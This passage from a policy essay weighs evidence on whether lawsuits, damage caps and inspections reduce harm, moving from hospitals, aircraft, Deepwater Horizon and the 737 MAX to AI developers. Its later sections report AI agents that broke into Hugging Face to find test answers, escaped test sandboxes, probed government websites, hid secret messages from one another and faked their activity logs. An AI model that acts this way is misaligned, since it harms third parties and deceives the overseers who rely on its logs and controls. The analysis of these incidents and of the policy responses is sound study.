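Congress also acted because lawsuits were driving vaccine makers out of the market, and their vaccines protected even people who hadn't bought them. A similar case for AI would need evidence that liability was stopping developers from offering comparably valuable models. In May 2026, while the Illinois shield was stalled in committee, Anthropic was reportedly arranging to raise $30 billion at a $900 billion valuation.

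## Has liability made other dangerous industries safer, and has regulation?

We can't separate the effect of liability from that of regulation in the history of vaccines. Economists have found cleaner comparisons in hospitals, small aircraft, medical devices and workplaces, where the law changed for some companies or victims but not for similar ones.

The evidence on whether liability deters harm is less clear than the theory. In *Does Tort Deter?*, van Rooij and Brownlee (2021) examined the published reviews of this research and found no conclusive answer in six of the seven areas the reviews covered. Cars are a typical case. Some places replaced drivers' liability with "no-fault" insurance, under which injured people claim from an insurer regardless of who caused the crash. Six studies found that fatal accidents then rose by 2% to 15%, and five found no effect.

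The exception was company directors' liability to shareholders. Companies that insured their directors against shareholder lawsuits were more likely to overpay for acquisitions and to have to correct their published accounts. But directors who expect trouble have more reason to want insurance, which could explain part of the link.

### Doctors with less to fear from lawsuits

The most evidence comes from hospitals. Many American states cap what an injured patient can receive for pain and suffering, but not for medical bills or lost wages. If the fear of lawsuits makes doctors careful, avoidable injuries should rise after a state adopts a cap.

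*The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that hospitals became less safe after states capped malpractice damages. It compared five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 with states that did not, counting events such as infections from catheters and surgical instruments left inside patients. The law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom, who reviewed an early version for Jotwell, reports that preventable injuries rose by 10% to 15% relative to 26 comparison states. Deaths did not rise. Black told Relias Media that hospitals make more mistakes after a cap, but not mistakes serious enough to kill patients.

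The injury counts come from billing records, which miss many injuries, and something else may have changed in those five states. Injuries rose both from mistakes that often lead to lawsuits, such as leaving an instrument inside a patient, and from infections that rarely do. Zabinski and Black attribute this to hospitals gradually taking less care overall, but a change unrelated to lawsuits could produce the same pattern.

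Their result is also surprising because doctors have little money at stake. Engstrom notes that only about 2% of patients injured by negligence sue. Insurance usually pays those who win, and premiums seldom depend on a doctor's own record.

Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, studied a more extreme case, in which some patients could not sue at all. American soldiers on active duty cannot sue over treatment by military doctors on a base, though their families can sue over treatment in the same hospitals. Soldiers can sue if a civilian hospital treats them, and many moved to civilian hospitals when several base hospitals closed during the period studied.

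Patients who could not sue received about 5% less inpatient care, measured by spending. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) reports that they also had 22% less diagnostic testing. Frakes and Gruber found no sign that these patients' health suffered, which implies that much of the extra testing protected doctors rather than patients. But soldiers are healthier than most patients, and military doctors are more likely than other doctors to earn a salary, so other hospitals might respond differently to liability. Frakes and Gruber call the evidence "suggestive".

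The two studies conflict less than they seem. Frakes and Gruber looked at outcomes such as deaths and readmissions, and neither study found an increase in deaths. Liability may prevent some injuries that patients survive while also leading to spending on tests that don't help them.

*How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), a review of more than 100 findings about malpractice reforms, reports that most other studies of caps have found no harm to patients. A hospital association, whose members benefit from caps, funded the review. The review also notes that a study can fail to find an effect because its estimates are imprecise. *The Impact of Damage Caps on Malpractice Claims* (Donohue and Ho) found that the usual before-and-after comparisons gave very different answers depending on the statistical model.

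One result in the review suggests that the standard of care may matter more than the size of awards. When states began judging doctors by national rather than local customs, injuries to mothers and other preventable complications fell in places where care had been poor. They did not measurably change where care was already good, as the theory of negligence predicts.

### Did limits on lawsuits save 24,000 lives?

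Liability could even increase deaths if it makes medicines, safety equipment or emergency doctors more expensive. Rubin and Shepherd (2007) tested this in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, using accidental deaths, excluding road deaths, in every American state from 1981 to 2000. They estimated that laws limiting lawsuits had prevented about 24,000 deaths overall.

That total combines laws that seemed to reduce deaths with laws that seemed to increase them. The last column of the table shows Rubin and Shepherd's estimates when they let each state follow its own long-term trend, in case the states that passed a reform were already becoming safer or more dangerous.

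| Reform | Estimated deaths, 1981–2000 | Effect on death rate | Effect allowing for state trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on product liability | 16,841 fewer | −3.8% | +0.1% |
| Stronger evidence required for punitive damages | 11,798 fewer | −2.6% | +0.9% |
| Limits on interest added to damages | 9,060 fewer | −4.9% | −1.7% |
| Caps on damages for pain and suffering | 5,242 fewer | −3.5% | −2.2% |
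| Deducting a victim's own insurance payments from damages | 14,160 more | +4.7% | +3.6% |
| Telling juries about those payments | 4,468 more | +2.4% | −1.2% |

Limits on product liability account for the largest reduction in deaths, but that reduction disappears in the last column. Only two estimates in that column are statistically significant, and the one for caps on pain and suffering is only weakly so. The other shows deaths rising when courts deduct insurance payments from damages. That reform is the most likely to leave an injurer paying nothing, so the study's most durable result supports the view that liability deters harm. Controlling for state trends can hide a real effect that builds up slowly, so the last column doesn't prove that the other reforms had no effect.

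Road deaths give another reason for doubt. In *Tort Reform and Motor Vehicle Deaths* (2006), Rubin and Shepherd estimated that the reforms of roughly the same period had caused about 7,500 extra road deaths. Requiring stronger evidence for punitive damages seemed to increase road deaths while reducing other deaths. Rubin and Shepherd could not identify how any of the reforms affected deaths, so it is hard to say whether this difference is real.

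Reducing one defendant's liability can also make another more careful. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect full damages from any one of the companies responsible, so the poorer ones can leave the richest to pay. Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2012) found in *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability* that accidental deaths fell as states limited this rule. They suggest that more of the people who might cause accidents then took care. With AI, a small business that deployed a model carelessly might expect victims to sue the developer instead.

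### Why small aircraft had fewer accidents

By the early 1980s, the typical maker of small aircraft faced as many as 900 lawsuits a year. Several makers cut production or stopped altogether, and in 1994 Congress barred most product liability claims over small aircraft more than 18 years old. By 2001, the number of lawsuits had fallen to about 80 a year.

Aircraft became less likely to crash once their makers were free of liability. In work published in 2012, the economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared aircraft younger and older than 18 years, before and after the law changed. The chance of an accident fell by about 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's description of the results in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

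This result is weaker evidence against liability than it seems, because the law couldn't change the design of aircraft that makers had sold 18 years earlier. It could affect only the behavior of owners and pilots, who had lost the prospect of compensation. An earlier version of the study, *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008), found that owners and pilots flew less often, flew less often at night, and wore seat belts and filed flight plans more often.

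Suppose a $3,000 annual refresher course would cut a pilot's chance of a $2 million crash by 0.2 percentage points, preventing $4,000 in expected losses. If the plane's maker would pay for half of any loss, the course would save the pilot's household only $2,000, so the pilot would skip it. Once the maker is no longer liable, the household bears the full loss and the course is worth its price.

Helland and Tabarrok describe this as a general problem. If the maker bears a share *s* of the loss, it has an incentive to prevent only that share, and the owner has an incentive to prevent only the rest, 1 − *s*. No division of a single loss gives both the full incentive. A court can partly reduce this problem by cutting a careless victim's award.

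Bystanders to an AI catastrophe could do little to protect themselves, so ending the developer's liability would not make them safer. Power companies and businesses that deploy AI agents are more like pilots, because they choose how much to rely on a model and which safeguards to put around it. If they expect the developer to pay for any harm, they may install fewer safeguards.

The study also can't measure how the law affected the design of new aircraft, the effect that matters most for new technology, because it compares aircraft designed long before the law. A maker designing an aircraft after 1994 knew that its liability would end after 18 years, and may have spent less on parts that wear out after that.

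### When suppliers stop selling

Lawsuits have led suppliers of implant materials, as well as vaccine makers, to leave a market. In the 1980s, the American company Vitek sold jaw implants coated with a material containing Teflon. Many broke apart in patients' bodies, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon. DuPont won most of the cases, but it and other large suppliers stopped selling plastics for permanent implants because a single lawsuit could cost more than they earned from these tiny sales.

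*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after this change. Implant patents fell by roughly a third relative to the others. Implant companies that had done nothing wrong lost materials they needed, while the suppliers' own patenting of plastics didn't measurably change. In 1998, Congress protected most suppliers of implant materials from liability claims over the implants.

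A later study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026), found a narrower effect. It matched lawsuits against leading device companies with the new products those companies introduced. After a lawsuit, both the defendant and its competitors launched fewer new devices of the type involved, but they launched as many devices of other types and filed as many patents as before.

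Neither study can show whether patients lost useful devices or avoided dangerous ones. Liability works as intended when it stops a company from selling a harmful implant. The Vitek case is more troubling because the company most to blame had no money left, so plaintiffs sued a richer company that had little control over the product. Cloud providers and chip makers could be sued in the same way if a small developer caused an AI disaster.

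### What inspections achieve

Researchers can test regulation more directly than liability, because an agency can choose at random whom to inspect. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency did so in industries with high injury rates. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

A 2012 paper in *Science* reported that workplace safety inspections reduced injury claims by 9.4% and the cost of those claims by 26%. The inspected companies were no more likely to close, and the researchers detected no loss of jobs or sales. Because the inspections were assigned at random, this is stronger evidence than any of the liability studies. Its main limitation is that it covers only hazardous workplaces in one state. It also measures injuries through workers' compensation claims, which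 leave out anyone who didn't file.

Inspections elsewhere have done less. The federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, used to target inspections at sites whose injury rates exceeded a set level. In a 2019 study, Ling Li and Perry Singleton compared sites just above that level with otherwise similar sites just below it. They found that inspections reduced injuries that kept people from their normal work, but only in the first year afterward. They found no effect on other injuries.

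In a Norwegian experiment that Stein Fosser reported in 1992, safety inspections did not reduce car accidents. Officials randomly assigned 204,000 cars to be inspected every year, once in three years or not at all. The inspections improved the cars' condition, but all three groups had the same accident rate, probably because drivers cause far more crashes than defects such as worn brakes do.

Every owner in that experiment could have complied without making the roads safer. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by requiring developers to fix the faults that are easiest to inspect. Norway had enough accidents to discover that its rule wasn't working, but an AI regulator may see too few to tell.

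Where researchers find effects from liability and inspection, both are around 10%. The comparison is rough because a cap removes only part of a hospital's liability and one inspection is only a small part of regulation. Still, both effects are much smaller than the halving of risk that the $200 million testing programme achieves in the earlier AI example.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst from a well that the rig Deepwater Horizon was drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. The resulting explosion killed 11 workers, and the well leaked for 87 days. Liability and regulation were both already in place. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 made BP liable without proof of carelessness, and the federal Minerals Management Service had approved the well.

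The Act capped an offshore operator's liability for damages at $75 million. By 2018, BP put its total cost at about $65 billion. Part of that sum was never subject to the cap, which didn't limit clean-up costs or fines. The cap also didn't apply if the operator had been grossly negligent or had broken a federal safety rule. Under pressure from the White House, BP waived the cap and put $20 billion into a fund for claims. In 2014, a federal judge found BP grossly negligent, so the cap would not have applied anyway.

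BP could pay because it was worth more than $180 billion before the accident. The law required offshore operators to show only that they could pay between $35 million and $150 million. If a small driller with $500 million in assets had owned the well, others would have borne nearly all the cost, regardless of the liability cap.

BP's wealth also makes the accident a difficult case for people who think liability deters harm. According to the presidential commission that investigated, the well was about six weeks behind schedule and $58 million over budget. A shortcut that raised the chance of a $65 billion loss by one in a thousand would have had an expected cost of $65 million, more than the entire overrun. BP had the money to pay for such a loss, and it had recently set aside about $2 billion for claims over an explosion at its Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people in 2005. But the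 commission found that BP and its contractors had no reliable way to notice when a decision that saved time also added risk.

The regulator, the Minerals Management Service, noticed no more than BP did. It leased the seabed to oil companies and collected billions of dollars from them, so strict safety rules could reduce its revenue. It had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf. An internal investigation found that one inspector had examined a company's platforms while negotiating for a job with that company.

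Its rules also did not require the test that mattered most or explain how to interpret it. Before leaving a well, a crew lowers the pressure inside to check that the cement at the bottom holds. The crew on the Deepwater Horizon misread the result and concluded that the well was sealed. In the early 1990s, the agency considered requiring companies to adopt full safety management systems, but it left them voluntary after the industry objected. The agency made them mandatory six months after the explosion, and the government later moved leasing and safety into separate agencies.

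### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation had a far stronger regulator. Kierans and colleagues recommend its system as a model for AI because aviation authorities require detailed documentation and outside checks of safety-critical software. The Boeing 737 MAX went through that system, but two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had added MCAS to make the MAX handle like older 737s. If regulators accepted that the models were similar enough, pilots could switch to the MAX without expensive simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines, a large customer, a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed that training.

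The FAA, which certifies American aircraft, lets a manufacturer's own employees approve much of the certification work on its behalf. For the 737 MAX, it initially delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by late 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. During development, Boeing changed MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, so that it could move the tail about four times as far as in the original design, but key FAA officials did not learn of the change. In a Boeing survey from that period, 39% of the employees who did this work for the FAA reported undue pressure.

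Delegation saves the regulator money and staff. In 2019, the FAA's acting head told the Senate that doing all this work itself would take the agency about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. An AI regulator would also have to choose between delegating the work and hiring people to do it, with far fewer experts to hire. Delegation is most dangerous when the employee who approves a design knows that delay will cost the employer a sale.

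Officials had another chance to act after the first crash. An FAA analysis in December 2018 estimated that without a fix, the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency had the power to ground the aircraft but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came three months after the analysis.

The payments that followed were large in total, but the part meant as punishment was small.

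| Cost to Boeing or its insurers | Amount |
|---|---|
| Criminal penalty, 2021 | $243.6 million |
| Compensation for airlines under the same agreement | $1.77 billion |
| Fund for victims' families under the same agreement | $500 million |
| Settlement with shareholders over the board's oversight, paid by insurers | $237.5 million |
| Penalty for misleading investors, 2022 | $200 million |
| Agreement to end the criminal case, 2025 | $1.1 billion, counting the fine already paid only once |
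| Total cost of the crashes and grounding, by common estimates | More than $20 billion |

Prosecutors based the $243.6 million penalty on what Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training. A penalty equal to the gain can't deter a company that has any chance of escaping it. The grounding, which lasted 20 months in the United States, cost Boeing far more than the fines because the company could not deliver aircraft and had to compensate customers.

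Individuals lost much less. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, left with about $62 million in stock and pension benefits and later paid a $1 million penalty. A jury acquitted the only employee prosecutors charged.

Losing $20 billion did not fix the quality problems in Boeing's factories either. In January 2024, a panel blew off a new 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that should have held it in place. The FAA then barred Boeing from increasing MAX production until quality improved, and kept that limit for more than a year.

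### From frequent accidents to rare ones

Researchers could measure the effect of caps and inspections because hospitals and factories injure people every week. Suppose five frontier AI developers each run a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe in any year, and a new law halves that risk. The chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe would rise from about 61% to 78%. Researchers would need about 4,700 developer-years of data without the law and another 4,700 with it to detect the reduction in risk by the usual statistical standards. Five companies would take nearly 1,900 years to produce that much data.

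A regulator also can't judge the risk of a catastrophe by counting small accidents. On the day the Deepwater Horizon exploded, managers from BP and the rig's owner were visiting, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to make someone miss a day's work. After the earlier Texas City explosion, an independent panel had warned BP not to treat low injury rates as proof that its plants were safe from major accidents. The precautions that prevent falls and cut fingers do little to stop a blowout. Weil recognised the same problem in AI, where a developer may take precautions that prevent only small accidents.

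Few patients injured by malpractice sue, but an insurer can nearly always pay those who win. After an AI catastrophe, victims would be much more likely to sue and much less likely to collect. Van Rooij and Brownlee describe an experiment in which students played a game and could claim damages from players who harmed them. The damages kept cooperation from breaking down only if claims were likely to be possible or the damages were three times the harm. If companies behave similarly, the near certainty of a lawsuit would strengthen deterrence for an AI catastrophe that the developer could pay for. The experiment offers little evidence about a catastrophe whose damages would far exceed the developer's assets.

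Both disasters came after warnings. Four months before the Deepwater Horizon exploded, another rig with the same owner nearly lost control of a well in the North Sea after its crew also trusted a successful pressure test. The owner wrote up the lessons, but they never reached the crew in the Gulf. After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA had a suspected cause and a forecast of more crashes. In each case, someone knew enough to act, but neither the threat of damages nor the regulator's powers made them do so in time.

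AI regulators could produce better evidence by copying California and choosing some inspections at random. Inspectors might test some models for one dangerous ability and other models for a different one, then record how often they found something the developer had missed and how quickly the developer fixed it. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials would have to randomise which models or abilities they inspect rather than which companies.

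## Have lawsuits and rules changed what AI developers do?

AI developers have made several safety changes soon after being sued, and others without being sued. Because lawsuits are not randomly assigned, the main evidence that they caused any of these changes is timing. But a company that made a change soon after a lawsuit may have been responding to bad publicity or a regulator's questions, or may already have been working on the change.

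### Teenagers and chatbots

Cases about suicide and self-harm provide the longest record.

| Change | Legal pressure shortly before | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024: Character.AI announces new limits for minors | Megan Garcia's suit, filed the same week | Safety work that the company said it had begun months earlier |
| December 2024: Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers | A suit by two Texas families, filed the same week | News coverage of both suits |
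| September 2025: OpenAI releases parental controls | The Raine family's suit in August | A federal inquiry into chatbots and a Senate hearing, both that month |
| October 2025: Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for under-18s | Suits by three more families in September | The same inquiry, a new California law and a Senate bill introduced the day before |
| August 2026: OpenAI introduces a version of ChatGPT for teenagers | Florida's suit and a subpoena from several states in June | Meta's $18 billion settlement over teenagers' use of social media, also in August |

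OpenAI's parental controls have the clearest link to a lawsuit. On 26 August 2025, the day Adam Raine's parents sued, the company said it was planning the controls, and it released them 34 days later. But it had added break reminders earlier that month, so it was already working on related problems. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were reviewing OpenAI's plan to restructure, also wrote to the company in early September about deaths linked to chatbots.

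Character.AI acted more slowly. It announced its ban on open-ended chats for minors a year after Garcia sued and five months after a judge let most of her claims proceed. The company attributed the decision to news reports and questions from regulators. The lawsuit may still have influenced it, since a defendant has good reason not to describe a change as a response to a lawsuit. The ban went further than the earlier changes, which only added precautions, because it reduced the risky activity itself.

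The lawsuits also added to the political pressure. The families' complaints made their children's conversations with chatbots public, and Raine's father and Garcia testified at the Senate hearing. Lawsuits may therefore have changed the companies' behaviour partly by giving reporters and regulators evidence to act on.

The version of ChatGPT for teenagers came too late to be a response to the Raine suit alone. The states' subpoena is another plausible cause, since ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says* reports that the states used it to ask about the safety of minors. Florida's suit is a less plausible cause because it followed two shootings in which the alleged gunmen had reportedly consulted ChatGPT, according to PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*.

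Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, two months after it introduced the teenage version. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that their allegations may all concern events before that version was introduced. The states reply that it is far from clear whether the current version is any safer. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of the new protections didn't work as intended. The changes show that companies responded to some kind of pressure, but they don't show that fewer young people were harmed.

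### The breach of Hugging Face

In the July 2026 break-in described earlier, OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to find the answers to a test of their hacking skills. According to *When AI Becomes The Hacker* (Zick, 2026), the breach began around 11 July and Hugging Face detected it two or three days later. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers on 21 July.

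About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. Anthropic then reported the three intrusions described earlier. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* adds that one of Meta's models hacked another company during a test, after a contractor's mistake gave the model internet access.

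Hugging Face had to contain and investigate the attack, but nobody reported a physical injury and the known financial losses were small. The company knew who had harmed it and had a plausible negligence claim, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said in August that he had no plans to sue. TechSpot's *Hugging Face CEO isn't suing OpenAI* reports that he instead asked for full records of what the models had done and for computing power to build defences. OpenAI had already given Hugging Face access to models that it reserves for trusted security teams.

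Delangue's choice may be sensible for his company. Suppose the breach cost Hugging Face $2 million, and a lawsuit would cost $1 million and have a 60% chance of recovering the full loss. Suing would gain the company $200,000 on average, which may be worth less than OpenAI's cooperation. A successful suit might also persuade every developer to contain its models better, but others would get most of that benefit. Victims therefore have too little reason to sue, just as developers have too little reason to take care. Delangue told CBS that he feared the spread of attacks by agents whose creators were not accountable.

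This is a serious problem for Weil's plan to use punitive damages after smaller accidents to charge developers for the risk of catastrophe. The breach was close to the near misses he describes, since models escaped their developer's control and did limited harm. But a jury can't award punitive damages unless somebody sues. Hugging Face could still change its mind and sue. Its customers, its employees or the owners of the four accounts might also have claims, though probably small ones.

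### When the states step in

State attorneys general can act when a victim won't. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 others told OpenAI to preserve its documents about the breach, to stop such tests until it could run them safely, and not to punish whistleblowers. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena three weeks later, and California's attorney general also opened an investigation.

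Six of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October had signed the August letter. Their suits cover rogue agents as well as chatbots, and some of the demands go far beyond compensating Hugging Face. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that these demands would restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI could show that the models were aligned with human values.

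The states are relying on consumer protection law, which is an awkward fit because the breach did not harm Hugging Face as a user of ChatGPT. They argue that OpenAI misled the public about how well it tests its products. This argument would be harder to make against a developer that had made no promises about safety.

The attorneys general could still uncover facts that voluntary investigations leave out. OpenAI let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, study the breach, but Mission Local reports that they could examine only 18 days of activity. The groups also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. The attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve records on those subjects, including any concerns raised about its safeguards.

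OpenAI's own technical report found that, before the Hugging Face breach, the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Negligence law applied to OpenAI throughout that period, but the threat of a lawsuit didn't make it respond in time.

### What developers did under California's rules

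SB 53 had also been in force for six months, but it did not make OpenAI report the breach. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that three of the law's four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as a bodily injury. The fourth requires that a model deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls, that this happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and that the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company could reasonably argue that the breach did not meet at least one of these conditions.

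When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, outsiders didn't know whether the models had tried to hide their actions. On 10 August, a state official told legislators that the breach did not meet the threshold. Later that month, METR reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which strengthens the case that they had deceived OpenAI. Whether the reporting rule applied depended on facts that came out only because OpenAI allowed an investigation that no law required.

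Voluntary disclosure was incomplete too. Hugging Face had already reported the attack to the FBI by the time OpenAI came forward. Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which OpenAI had not disclosed. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that other developers' silence doesn't mean they have had no such incidents.

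SB 53 has probably had more effect on what developers write. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in 2023, two years before California passed the law, so SB 53 can't be the reason that document exists. But the company later wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to address its legal duties. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the Preparedness Framework as covering practices that sometimes go beyond what the law requires. If SB 53 binds OpenAI only to the second document, the company could break the more ambitious promises in the first without breaking the law.

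A duty to keep promises can also discourage companies from making them. According to a Future of Life Institute assessment cited by KQED, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger levels. Competition is at least as likely as legal duty to explain these changes. In April 2025, five months before SB 53 became law, OpenAI had already given itself room to relax some safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without them.

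Even the remaining promises are hard to enforce. In February 2026, critics alleged that OpenAI had released a model without following its own safety plan. OpenAI called the plan's wording "ambiguous", according to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026). In August, the chair of the California Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Outsiders can check whether a company has published a framework. Large developers must also send the state summaries of internal risks, usually every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, but outsiders can't see those summaries.

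The breach did change OpenAI's position on the law. The company had opposed the stricter SB 1047, but The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that it now wants SB 53 strengthened. This lobbying could lead to duties that bind both OpenAI and its competitors, even if OpenAI takes no more care itself in the meantime.

### Why OpenAI paused its training

OpenAI took its most expensive safety measures without a court order or a regulator's instruction. Soon after the breach, it stopped its most capable models from running code in its research systems until it had set up safer ways to run it. On 18 August, it announced that it had also paused some training of its newest models for two weeks and was still delaying its largest planned run of that kind.

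OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: the breach and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. It does not mention lawsuits or legislation. The second reason matches OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level of capability. OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might have reached that level.

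Legal pressure could still have played a part. The attorneys general had sent their letter two weeks before the announcement, and the EU's duties had become enforceable that month. The July breach would also make it hard for OpenAI to tell a jury in a later case that it had no reason to expect its models to escape from a test. The company may have responded to the threat of liability before anyone sued.

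The second pause was broader. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's incident report also links the pause to the escape on 20 September. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. That timing would suggest a response to bad publicity, but by OpenAI's dates, the pause began five days before the disclosure.

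OpenAI had other reasons to be cautious. It had filed preliminary papers to sell shares to the public, and another escape could have alarmed investors. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, describes resignations and viral warnings from former researchers before the September pause, and reports that OpenAI was short of computing power. That shortage would have made a pause easier to accept, since the company could use the chips freed by the pause to serve customers.

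The pauses also took place under some legal obligations. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that has criticised OpenAI's restructuring, points out that attorneys general had obtained commitments from the company about safety decisions of this kind. If OpenAI had carried on as before, the attorneys general could have asked whether it was keeping those commitments.

The evidence best fits the view that OpenAI was reacting to failures it could no longer ignore, with the law as one of several pressures. The pauses don't show that voluntary restraint is reliable, because OpenAI chose when to stop and restart. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was halting development. OpenAI seems to accept part of this criticism. Three days before its second pause ended, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued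 that developers should have to document a training run's safety before continuing it.

### Protecting users and preventing catastrophe

The changes that most clearly followed lawsuits do little to prevent catastrophe. Parental controls and a ban on teenagers' chats don't stop an attacker from using a model against a power grid, or a model from escaping a test environment. In Weil's terms, these precautions have an elasticity close to zero, because they prevent ordinary injuries without reducing catastrophic risk.

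The changes OpenAI made after the breach are more relevant. It now isolates its riskiest work more strictly and monitors its most capable models for attempts to get around their controls. It estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Frontier training no longer has live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. These measures could prevent a much worse escape but would do little about a customer who misuses a released model or a thief who steals one.

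Some precautions could reduce both harm to individual users and the risk of catastrophe. The Raine family claims that OpenAI rushed its safety testing. If that claim leads OpenAI to test future models for longer, the tests could reveal dangerous hacking skills as well as harmful advice to teenagers. But a company that wants to end such a case at low cost can change the chatbot without delaying its releases for more testing.

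The October suits will show whether the states press for both kinds of change. Meta's settlement in August dealt with child safety, where officials could ask for specific product features and parents could see whether Meta had added them. OpenAI could offer the states similar terms for ChatGPT. The states would find it much harder to write and check terms for containing an unreleased model, so they might accept protections for teenagers and drop their demands about rogue agents.
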